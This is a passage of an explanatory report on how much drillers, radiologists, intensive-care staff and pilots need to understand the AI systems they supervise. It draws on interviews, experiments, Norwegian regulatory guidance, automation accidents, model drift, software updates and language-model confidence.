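A better test would give every driller the general-level briefing, then give one group a lesson on the algorithm and another group the same amount of practice with recorded failures. It would measure prediction, correction and error-catching separately. It would need about 35 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, as in the letter-writing experiment, and about 175 in each group for an effect of 0.3, which is more typical of the apartment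 experiments.

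## What people in safety-critical jobs report, and what regulators ask

Most of those experiments used volunteers doing tasks outside their own jobs. In interviews, researchers have also asked drilling and hospital workers what users need to know about AI systems. Interviews are good evidence of what happens at work, such as whether crews get any training, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge is enough, because people can feel well informed and still miss an error.

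### Mental models in the Norwegian petroleum industry

In 2021 the consultancy Safetec carried out a study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, now called Havtil, on how people work with machine-learning systems in hazardous operations. *Et menneskesentrert perspektiv på kognitiv teknologi i petroleumsindustrien* ("A human-centred perspective on cognitive technology in the petroleum industry"; Ernstsen, Aulie and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research literature and reports on 15 interviews with 31 people from 10 companies, including oil companies, drilling contractors and suppliers. It describes the interviewees by type of company, not by job, so it is unclear how many of them had to act on a system's output themselves.

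Ernstsen and colleagues conclude that users need to understand how a system works to work well with it. They say training, use and a transparent data model are important for forming a good mental model. The data model is the part of the system that turns inputs into outputs, and it is transparent if people can understand how the two are connected. This conclusion lends some support to the idea that training and use build mental models, but the researchers argue mainly from the research literature and do not report how many of the drillers they interviewed agreed.

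The interviews also help explain why users' mental models are often poor. Ernstsen and colleagues divide development into an early phase, when developers choose algorithms and train the data model, and a late phase, when they build it into the control system and test it. Users often join only in the late phase. At that point they have no well-developed mental model of how the system works and few words for discussing it, so they don't know what they could usefully comment on, and most of their feedback is about the screen.

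A driller who joined the kick adviser's development before anyone chose the training data could tell the developers that crews often move mud between tanks while drilling, but one who joined late might only suggest a different colour for the warning.

Interviewees gave five reasons for leaving users out of the early phase. The work was too technical for users, they might misinform the developers, and no suitable methods existed for involving them. Users were also too scarce to spare, and some future systems had no users yet. Some companies gave the early work to subcontractors with little or no experience of offshore operations.

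Early involvement might also affect how people react to a system's mistakes. Ernstsen and colleagues cite research in which simple errors quickly destroyed people's trust in a system when they occurred during training or operation, but did not seem to when people saw them during development.

*Cognitive technology development and end-user involvement in the Norwegian petroleum industry* (Sætren, Ernstsen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern. Users were hardly involved when developers designed algorithms and training data, but much more involved in offshore testing and later improvements. This journal article also draws on interviews with 31 people from 10 companies, apparently the same interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

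### Whether users need to know why

The people Ernstsen and colleagues interviewed did not think users would need to specialise in data science, since data engineers could consult them when choosing and training the algorithms. Users would need to know enough to take part in those discussions, interpret the output and understand what the system can't do. Interviewees found it hard to be more specific, and the study reports great uncertainty in the industry about what to require.

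Some interviewees considered it an absolute requirement to know why a data model makes a given prediction before using the model in safety-critical operations. This seems to contradict the claim that a general understanding is enough, but the extent depends on what "why" means. In the study, it mostly means seeing how the inputs relate to the output. A prediction can be correct even when it is unclear what led to it, and errors are then hard to diagnose.

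Suppose the kick adviser's screen shows that a jump in the flow-out reading set off a warning, while the pit volume stayed level. The driller can then have someone check the flow sensor. To do this, the driller needs a reason for this particular warning as well as a sense of how reliable the adviser usually is, but doesn't need to know the network's mathematics. A general-level understanding combined with a good display would meet the stricter standard, but training alone would not.

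Interviewees also distinguished between theoretical and operational explainability. Engineers with time to analyse a prediction may be able to work out what caused it, but this doesn't help a driller who has to respond at once. Interviewees said that even complex models based on the laws of physics can be hard to explain during an operation, although engineers can explain them afterwards. People also meant different things by "explainability", and the differences did not follow company, industry or profession.

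The study's date matters because in 2021 the researchers found only simple, interpretable models in operational use. They found no projects, even at the concept stage, that used black-box models (models too complicated for people to follow) in safety-critical operations. Interviewees said that explainability had not been a problem because people could easily see a model's inputs and how much weight it gave them. A requirement to know why a model gave its output is little burden when every system already meets it. A company that wanted a kick adviser built on a neural network would have to drop the requirement, give up the adviser, or add a tool that approximately explains the network's outputs.

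Interviewees agreed that trust was important but disagreed about how users acquire it. Some thought it came from repeated successful use, and others from understanding the system, including its inputs, how it processes them and what not to use it for. A system that rarely fails can go a long time without failing, so repeated success could lead a driller to trust the adviser heavily without knowing its limits.

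### Crews and automated drilling

*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) covers two projects that automated parts of drilling. It draws on interviews with 27 professionals, including people from rigs, oil companies and suppliers. The systems monitored drilling parameters and supported decisions, and one project also put robots on the drill floor. It isn't clear that any of these systems used machine learning, but the crews had to supervise software that others had built, much as the driller does with the kick adviser.

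Several interviewees said that people had trouble understanding what a system did and the calculations behind it. As a result, crews sometimes didn't use a system when it could have helped. Interviewees also described crews switching off systems that were fully adequate for the operation.

This is some of the best workplace evidence that not knowing a system's inner workings causes problems. But the crews had other reasons to be confused. Different suppliers had designed screens for the same cabin, each with its own logic. Interviewees also found the new systems' alarms unintuitive and the training on them inadequate. Learning the calculations would have solved neither problem. The consequence interviewees described was under-use, so their accounts don't show whether knowing the calculations would have helped anyone catch a wrong output.

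Some systems turned themselves off at their operating limits, leaving the operator to decide what to do next with a poor grasp of what had been happening. Crew members had little experience of situations near these limits, so they asked for simulator training on them. Their request fits the spacecraft experiments, in which students who had experienced failures in training checked more afterwards.

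Crews often did not get such training. Some suppliers' staff said nobody would need training once the robots arrived. The projects had no adequate standard for what users should be able to do, and when shift rotations left gaps, companies sent untrained people offshore to use the systems. Whole teams also lacked simulator training, possibly because of its cost. But one supplier built a full-scale test facility where people could practise taking over by hand, and in one project a team visited the rigs to find out how crews used and understood the system, which could reveal a false belief before it caused an accident.

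Petroleum workers mention training, team discussion and perceived complexity in interviews, but separately and not always in connection with AI. Drillers told Roberts and colleagues that talking to coworkers shaped their picture of the well. Interviewees told Holen and colleagues about systems that seemed hard to understand and went unused. The petroleum trade journal JPT describes a drilling adviser that drillers used less when engineers did not encourage them to. One rig supervisor began to see it as a support tool after its developers let drillers ignore mild cases of stick-slip, in which the drill bit repeatedly catches and breaks free. None of these accounts compares the three influences or measures how much any of them changed a person's mental model.

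People can learn things from using a system that they didn't learn from having it explained. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes a software assistant that helped factory workers share what they knew. The researchers explained it in person and put up posters, but many workers fully understood the idea only once the system was running. If drillers are similar, a briefing before installation will need a follow-up some weeks later.

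### Radiologists who use AI every day

The clearest statement that users don't need to understand the algorithm comes from medicine. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. All the radiologists had used such software for four years and still used it daily. They read an average of about 31 chest X-rays a day.

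Both groups thought users needed a conceptual understanding of how the system produces its output, what it has learned to detect and what its limits are, but not technical expertise in algorithms. A radiologist with 24 years' experience said, "You don't need to understand deep algorithms, just where the answers come from."

The radiologists still wanted quite a lot of information, including the system's sensitivity (how often it detects a disease that is present), its specificity (how often it finds nothing when the disease is absent), and which findings it was good and bad at. They valued confidence levels for each finding and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that the system flags as suspicious. Some also wanted to know how the system calculated the confidence levels or reached its answer. The AI experts wanted users to know about the training data as well.

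Radiologists also relied on domain knowledge. They could often recognise a false alarm because they knew that a nipple shadow or the lead of a heart monitor can look like disease. Several said they studied the X-ray and formed a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then went back to the image to examine any disagreement. A driller who works out what the well should be doing before looking at the adviser follows the same order. The researchers asked radiologists about their routine but did not watch them work, so it's unclear how often they kept to it on a busy day.

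The radiologists said that with experience they learned where the software often went wrong and rechecked those findings more carefully. The recurring errors they described were mainly false alarms, which are visible on the screen. Missed abnormalities are easier to overlook, as missed kicks are for drillers, so experience may teach users more about false alarms than about misses.

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose a course based on the interviews. The last column of the table adapts it to the kick adviser.

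| Module | Content for radiologists | Equivalent for the driller |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The system's purpose and, in outline, how it generates outputs | The adviser compares surface readings with past drilling and warns of a possible kick |
| Capabilities and limitations | Reliable and unreliable findings, common false alarms, sensitivity and specificity | Rates of missed kicks and false warnings, including after pump restarts and during mud transfers |
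| Training data and validation | What the data contained and how developers tested the system | Which kinds of wells and operations the records covered |
| Interpreting outputs | What heatmaps and confidence levels mean, and when to verify a finding | What a warning and a silence mean, and when to run a flow check |

Only the third module goes much beyond a general understanding. It is useful in practice because a driller who knows that the AI adviser was trained on data from shallow wells has a reason to doubt its advice in a deep one, even if nobody has measured its failures there.

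The fourth module may be harder to teach than it looks. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place, and Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong add that heatmaps can look plausible without reliably showing what a prediction was based on. They also cite a test of another chest X-ray system, in which radiologists did not know how to interpret the confidence values. Reports took 14 seconds (33 per cent) longer with that system, but the difference was not statistically significant.

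The paper does not test the course. All the radiologists behind it had at least five years in the profession and long experience of using AI, so they may have forgotten what they once found confusing. Each also had their own system in mind, because the researchers did not show everyone the same example.

### Intensive-care staff and explained alerts

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care and asked them to judge specific outputs of a system that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition sets off the hospital's usual early-warning score. None of the 14 had used AI-driven decision tools, and three worked with paper charts.

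The researchers showed them a prototype with real patient data. Each alert came with the three factors that, according to one explanation method, had contributed most to it. A second method explained the same alert differently. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, while none of the second method's factors did. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

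These disagreements did not worry the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said that she or her colleagues would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, and would then find out what was wrong with the patient. Twelve of the 14 saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient in light of everything else they knew.

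This attitude makes sense when people can check an alert independently. A nurse can examine the patient and a driller can run a flow check, so neither has to judge the alert from the explanation alone. They would need more from an explanation if the system recommended something risky or hard to undo. One doctor made a similar distinction, trusting such a system to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

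However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews can't show whether the same people would have noticed a false alert or been misled by a convincing explanation. There is some reason for concern, because 12 participants linked trust to how well the system's output agreed with their own thinking. If a doctor and the system make the same mistake, an explanation that fits the doctor's view will seem especially trustworthy.

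Participants thought that explanations would most help junior staff and people facing complex or unfamiliar cases. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when people first meet a system, and less once they know from experience that it is useful. That is plausible, but the researchers interviewed participants only once, about a system that no participant had used at work. Only a study that followed users over months could show whether their need for explanations declined, and whether they were still catching errors by then.

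### Feeling informed and catching errors

The Thai radiologist who said that doctors need not understand deep algorithms also said that teaching them where the answers come from would keep them from questioning every output unnecessarily. This is a benefit if the system is usually right and checks take time. But in the disaster-relief experiment, people who received an accurate description of their AI agents opened less of the underlying data and made worse decisions when the agents' maps conflicted. Doctors who question fewer outputs might be skipping only needless checks or necessary ones too, and they could feel equally well informed in either case.

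People can also understand an output without acting on it. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers tried an AI assistant in two traffic situations and rated it on a five-point scale. They found its output easy to understand, with an average of 4.1 in one of the ratings. But when asked whether they were likely to change their decision because of it, their median answer was 2 (somewhat disagree). They may have already chosen well, or they may have been stubborn, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing whose decisions were right.

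People can perform well with an AI system without having a good mental model of it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compared ways of familiarising people with an AI agent that worked alongside them. Those who learned by trying it out often scored highly but had a less developed mental model of the agent. The paper recommends combining documents with structured training and free exploration.

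In interviews afterwards, many participants wanted to understand how the agent made decisions, so that they could predict it, and what its strengths and weaknesses were, so that they could divide the work. People with experience of AI wanted more technical information than the others, but they often wrongly applied what they knew about other AI systems to this one. People without AI experience held common misconceptions. The amount of detail that people ask for may therefore reflect their background more than the demands of the task. An engineer on the rig who knows about neural networks could ask for details that don't help anyone detect a kick, and could be as wrong as the driller about when this adviser fails.

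Most of the people Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed thought doctors more often trusted AI too little than too much. Interviews are likely to give this impression whether or not it is true. Doctors who ignore a correct output may learn of the mistake from the patient's later diagnosis, and colleagues can see when someone refuses to use a system, but doctors can't report accepting a wrong output if they never noticed the error. Some participants described over-reliance in others, including new graduates who accepted outputs without question and doctors who were afraid to disagree with the AI.

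Small samples add to the uncertainty. If one radiologist in ten held a certain view, a random group of 11 would still have about a 31 per cent chance (0.9^11) of including nobody who held it. The researchers also chose people for their experience or found them through professional contacts, so these groups were not random. The same caution applies to *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, which is based on interviews with four experienced pilots. The pilots discussed screens and controls, but they worried much more that an autonomous system would become a burden when a flight grew too complex for it. That concern is about the system's limits, which the radiologists and drilling crews also most wanted to know.

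### What regulators ask of companies

Havtil does not prescribe a fixed amount of AI knowledge for drillers. Its rules are technology-neutral and mostly state what a company must achieve, not how. In May 2025 it sent the industry a memorandum explaining how these rules apply to AI. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* says the memorandum confirms, among other things, that companies must manage risks and safety barriers for AI as they do for other technology. A barrier is anything that prevents an accident or limits its harm, which on some rigs could include a driller who responds to a kick adviser.

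In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a 2025 presentation for the regulator Havtil, Bergh says users should understand how the system works, when it will work and when it won't. The last two items describe the error boundary. The first could mean anything from an outline to the full algorithm, and Bergh doesn't specify which, but notes that different users may have different needs. Bergh also asks developers to communicate uncertainty and companies to provide adequate training.

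One of Bergh's examples is an AI system that detects kicks and then carries out a series of commands itself. If its training data included too few unusual cases, it might not recognise the combination of readings that indicates a kick.

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who all work for the regulator, observe that many models are 70, 80 or 90 per cent accurate in testing. Because kicks are rare, most of a kick adviser's warnings would be false even at 90 per cent accuracy.

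According to DNV (2024), the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the offshore industry to count as high-risk, because the Act treats energy production as critical infrastructure. For the kick adviser, effective oversight would require at least a screen that shows when the adviser has lost a sensor. Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* describes how drillers who lack insight into an autonomous drilling system can find it hard to intervene in time.

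Havtil warns most strongly against overconfidence in human monitoring. Many companies assume someone will always be there to notice when the AI fails and to intervene. Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at Havtil, points out that people have a limited ability to monitor automated systems without losing track of the situation, and become less able to intervene effectively over time. She adds that many digital projects don't adequately address the known tendency to trust automated decisions too much. A driller could know all the adviser's limits and still miss a kick late in a long, quiet shift, so passing an exam on the adviser doesn't prove that the driller will catch its mistakes.

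Lootz and colleagues base their concerns on audits, meetings and studies since 2018, and they describe several gaps that bear on what users can know:

- Companies have paid little attention so far to the training and exercises that users of AI will need.
- Suppliers do not always tell buyers what kind of digital solution they are getting, or when they change or update it. Documents on the data and the version in use are sometimes missing. A driller can't learn the adviser's current limits if the company doesn't know them.
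- User representatives sometimes join projects late, or concentrate on normal operations and not on what happens in a failure or an accident.
- Risk assessments tend to consider one person working with one system, although a driller's cabin often contains several people and many systems.

These observations come from a regulator that looks for problems, and the paper does not report how many projects had each problem. It also mentions developers who knew the industry's hazards well and were keen to test their systems properly. Still, the gaps match what Holen and colleagues heard about training and what Ernstsen and colleagues heard about late involvement.

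The industry has also had little chance to learn from AI failures. In 2025 Havtil said that it had received no reports of AI-related incidents, that nobody had investigated one, and that no criteria existed for reporting them. The lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that the systems are safe. Without reports, a crew can't learn from another rig's missed kick unless someone happens to tell them. A shared log of failures would give trainers real cases to use in the simulator.

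Companies that want a more detailed guide can use *CRIOP* (2025), the Norwegian research institute SINTEF's method for reviewing control rooms. It includes a checklist on training and competence and an appendix of guidelines on collaboration between people and AI.

Norwegian rules provide a way to test whether users understand enough. Before a company uses new technology, it must set criteria for developing, testing and using it, and those criteria must reflect the real conditions of use. A company could test the driller and the kick adviser together and set separate limits on how many simulated kicks the pair may miss during ordinary drilling, pump restarts and mud transfers. The tests could include kicks for which the adviser gives no warning. If drillers with a general-level understanding stayed within every limit, the results would be much better evidence than an interview that they knew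 enough for those conditions.

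## Where a general-level understanding falls short

Even a good result on such a test would apply only to an advisory system that leaves the driller in charge, behaves the same from week to week and gives warnings the crew can check. Many systems lack at least one of these features. Operators can sometimes make up for this by learning more about the system, but often they need a better display or a safety barrier that works without their action.

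### Taking over control

An operator who has to take over from a system that controls a process needs to know not only the system's purpose and usual reliability, but also which mode it is in, what it has just done, and what it will stop doing when they touch the controls.

Pilots have struggled for decades to understand cockpit automation. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. It also cites a review that identified poor understanding of the automation and poor visibility of its behaviour as two of the biggest factors in such accidents.

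Asiana Airlines flight 214 is a well-documented example. In July 2013 the crew of this Boeing 777 were landing at San Francisco by eye and found themselves too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next:

| Point in the approach | What the crew did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the normal path | The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster | It began to climb, because the altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft |
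| Moments later | He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, switched to "hold", a mode in which it does not control speed |
| 500 feet | They continued the approach | It was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute with the engines at idle, and had just slowed to the correct 137 knots |
| About 200 feet | They realised that they were too low and too slow | It kept slowing |
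| Below 100 feet | They tried to abandon the landing | It no longer had the speed to climb away, and hit the seawall |

Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the 777, expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. The NTSB criticised the crew's handling of the approach, but also found that Boeing's documents and the airline's training had not adequately described this complicated automation.

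The pilot needed one more fact, that nothing controls the speed in hold mode, but he did not need the autothrottle's equations. The state-merging method would have kept hold mode separate for the same reason. However, this fact helps only a pilot who notices the change of mode, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit did, although the display showed it. The NTSB therefore also recommended work on alerts to warn crews when an aircraft is dangerously low and slow for its phase of flight.

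Drilling may be heading for similar problems. Havtil describes a 2026 article in which Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute NORCE work through three "what if" scenarios:

- An autonomous drilling system makes decisions in real time using uncertain data. The driller can't see enough of what it is doing to intervene in time.
- An AI system runs managed pressure drilling, in which equipment at the surface controls the pressure in the well. The operator only supervises, and loses track of the situation because the basis for the system's decisions is not visible enough.
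- A planning tool built on a language model produces a plan with errors in it. People who don't understand the tool's limits use the plan wrongly.

These are thought experiments, but the first two resemble what the regulator has seen on real equipment. In a 2025 audit report on the oil company Vår Energi, Havtil says it had already found automated drilling systems that, in several situations, did not present information in a way that let staff step in effectively when the automation failed.

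The tasks left to people make this harder. Staff from the regulator write in Drilling Contractor (2024) that people get the jobs that are too complex, rare or irregular to automate, such as dealing with unexpected drilling conditions. A driller would therefore take over when the well is most difficult, after weeks with little practice.

People are bad at noticing when they have lost track of what is going on, so a rule telling them to take over whenever that happens would not help much. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they did. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent.

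Mihai recommends a technical remedy called Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator, which gives the operator time to work out what is happening. The pressure controller discussed earlier switched straight to manual control if the driller raised the pump rate after a sensor failure. With a safe mode, it might reject the new pump rate, hold the pressure as steady as it could and display the reason. The driller would still have to know how to control the pressure by hand, but would no longer need to remember a rare transition under stress.

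### When conditions drift

A general-level understanding includes knowing how reliable a system usually is, but this can change without anyone modifying the system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how a system performs worse when the data it receives in use differs from its training data. For example, a hospital may replace its record-keeping software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Its patients may change as the neighbourhood gets richer. News of a celebrity's illness may bring in many people who would not otherwise have seen a doctor.

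A rig changes too. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report DNV prepared for Havtil, lists physical changes to equipment, changes in staff skills and revised procedures among the causes of deterioration. Markussen and colleagues also warn that an AI system will not necessarily raise an alarm when it meets a situation it was not trained for. A kick adviser could miss more kicks after the crew fits a new type of flow sensor, and the screen would look the same as before.

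Drillers can't be expected to discover this from experience. Suppose the adviser's miss rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Over the next 20 kicks it would miss four on average. But an adviser still at 10 per cent would miss four or more about 13 per cent of the time, and one at 20 per cent would miss three or fewer about 41 per cent of the time. So even a complete record of 20 kicks, which could take years to collect, would not reliably show whether the adviser had got worse.

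Knowing more therefore helps drillers little here, except that they can learn to report changes on the rig that could affect the adviser. Markussen and colleagues recommend continuously checking the quality of incoming data and regularly testing the model against new conditions. Software can compare current sensor readings with the training data without waiting for a kick, and a large difference would be a reason to tell the crew that the old miss rate may no longer apply.

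### When an update moves the errors

Developers often retrain a system to correct drift, which creates a different problem for its users. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, and may now make wrong decisions about patients she used to handle well.

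The researchers tested the idea with the production-line game described earlier, in which players learned when to trust an AI called Marvin. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, in one of three ways:

- **Same boundary.** Marvin failed on the same kind of object as before, but less often overall.
- **Compatible.** The failures shrank to part of the old group. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares.
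- **Incompatible.** Marvin now failed on objects that it used to get right.

Players who received the compatible update scored higher than players whose Marvin never changed. Those who received the incompatible update scored lower than players with no update, even though the update made Marvin more accurate. Their scores dipped after the change, then stabilised as they learned the new pattern, helped by feedback that a rig doesn't provide.

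A made-up example shows how large the effect could be on a rig. Out of 100 kicks, the old adviser misses 15, all during mud transfers. The driller knows this, runs a flow check during every transfer, and catches all 15. The new version misses only 10, but they all happen during ordinary drilling, which the transfer checks don't cover.

| | Old version | New version, same driller habits |
|---|---|---|
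| Kicks the adviser misses | 15 | 10 |
| Of those, kicks the driller's checks catch | 15 | 0 |
| Kicks that both miss | 0 | 10 |

The adviser has improved by 5 percentage points, but the crew, which used to miss no kicks, now misses one in ten. The driller also still spends time on checks during transfers that the new version handles well.

Bansal and colleagues propose a score for measuring this before release:

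compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The old version of the kick adviser caught 85 kicks and the new one catches 75 of those, so the compatibility score is 75/85, or 88 per cent. The researchers calculated the score for simulated updates to systems that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Each new version did better overall than the one it replaced, but compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. At the lowest score, the new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right. These updates were unusually drastic, because the old versions had learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000. A routine update to a mature product would probably change less.

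Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors when they retrain the system. In the simulations, a small penalty made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing for very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. Operators have no influence over this choice, so the buyer would have to ask for the penalty.

Hatherley points out that if two hospitals retrain the same product on their own patients' data, a doctor who enters identical details at each can get different diagnoses. A driller who transfers between rigs could have the same problem with two copies of one adviser, and would have no reason to suspect it if both screens showed the same name.

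People may also fail to lower their trust when they should. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. An update notice that reads only "accuracy improved" would encourage this. Before the first shift with the new version, the driller needs to know in which conditions it performs better and in which it performs worse. That information can correct misplaced trust, but someone has to get it by testing both versions on the same recorded wells.

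### When the operator has no independent check

Much of the argument for a general-level understanding depends on the flow check, which lets a driller test a warning without knowing more about the adviser. Without such a check, knowing that a system is right nine times in ten doesn't help the operator recognise when it is wrong.

Hatherley describes a specialist who favours one treatment while an AI system recommends another. The specialist can't question the system as they would a colleague. Some philosophers advise following whichever of the two is more reliable, but Hatherley points out that this may depend on whether reliability is measured in the general population, the local community or patients with one particular disease. The specialist may have no good reason to choose one of these groups over the others.

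People who overrule a model on subjects they don't know can do worse than if they had accepted its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions together with a language model's answer and explanation. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. They agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those same questions. The model got about half of all the questions right, so participants did tend to disagree with it where it was less accurate.

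The researchers also tested explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure". People became better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, but they did not answer more questions correctly. Someone who knows an output is doubtful still needs another way to find the right answer.

Experts may also be unable to check the AI's output if they have the knowledge but not the data. Two readings that share a source can both be wrong in the same direction and mislead a driller, and Markussen and colleagues point out that one software fault can corrupt both the AI system's inputs and the measurements on the operator's screen. They add that an override button is not an independent barrier if it depends on software running on the same hardware as the AI. Small deviations are hard for anyone to spot, which matters most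 on wells with a narrow margin between safe and unsafe pressure.

Markussen and colleagues write that a person who has to recognise an unsafe state from raw measurements needs deep insight into the process, which in most cases is far more valuable than insight into how the AI algorithm works. This supports leaving the algorithm out of a driller's training, but it also means that a short course on the adviser can't replace years of experience with wells. Where even an expert would lack independent data, the company has to supply it, for instance by running a non-AI simulation alongside the AI system and showing the operator when the two disagree.

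### Fluent answers from language models

A kick adviser either gives a warning or doesn't, whereas a language model gives its answer and reasons in well-written paragraphs. People are used to treating a clear, detailed answer as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. In NORCE's planning scenario, an error in the drilling plan would be worded as confidently as the rest. Markussen and colleagues expect such plans to be convincing enough that people agree with them instead of examining them. They also worry that people who use language models for harmless office work will be just as relaxed when using them in dangerous operations.

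Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that the answers were correct, then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

| Who judged the answers | Score |
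|---|---|
| People reading the model's normal explanations | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| The model's own internal probabilities | 0.75 to 0.78 |

The models held information about their own reliability that did not reach the reader. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers. A driller who asks a planning tool for more detail could become more confident in a bad plan.

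The models in this experiment, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied. Newer models can be much better at stating how sure they are, but this depends on the model and the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

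*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a text, and confident mistakes had also become rare for the best models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80 per cent or more in 0.3 per cent of its answers. The figure was about 3 per cent for two other models, Carbon and Argon, and 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose average confidence was 43 per cent although it was right 5 per cent of the time.

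A small case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), had a worse result. It tested six models on guessing writers' ages, and for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. One model gave a detailed diagnosis of its own error, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the passages blind. Asking a language model to explain its mistake is therefore not a reliable way to prevent further mistakes.

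None of these tasks involved drilling. An operator who sees "90 per cent sure" on a planning tool needs to know how often the current version of that tool has been right about similar plans when it gave that figure. If nobody has measured this, the number deserves little weight.

### Success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones

People usually assume that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one of the same kind. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated in a similar way, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

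Generalising from a model's past answers can make a more capable model more dangerous to rely on. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers, across 79 kinds of task. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a strong model succeed at some tasks are encouraged to rely on it for others it can't do, whereas a weak model's obvious failures discourage them from using it.

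The assumption that models have difficulty with the same things people do has been wrong to different degrees on different tasks. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles. More than 80 per cent of people found words such as "data" and "papa", which the models missed over 92 per cent of the time. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), by contrast, many of the exam questions that students found hard were trivial for the models.

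More recent evidence is mixed. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six kinds of task and found that both tended to struggle with the same kinds. This agreement was generally closer for better models, but it was much weaker within each kind of task. For example, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. An operator's sense of difficulty may therefore be a fair guide to which broad jobs a model can do, but a poor one to which individual answers need checking.

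The model's own rating of a problem's difficulty may not help either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers added a misleading detail to problems from a graduate economics exam. It did the most damage on the problems that the models had rated as easy. A drilling plan contains many details that are true but irrelevant to a given calculation, so a model could get a routine step wrong in the same way.

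A general-level understanding can include a warning that the tool sometimes fails on easy things, but not which ones. It would be more useful to test the tool on the rig's routine calculations, including those that seem too simple to need testing, and to use ordinary software to redo any calculation that has a fixed formula.

### Agents that work through many steps

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of giving one answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that much of the oversight of generative AI falls to its users. Suppliers of chat systems tell users that the system can make mistakes and to check important information, but the user of an agent may see only the last step.

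The reliability of a single step is a misleading guide to the reliability of a long plan. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, ten steps will all be right about 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10), and 50 steps about 36 per cent of the time. Someone who has checked a few steps and found them correct could easily overestimate the finished plan's reliability by a wide margin.

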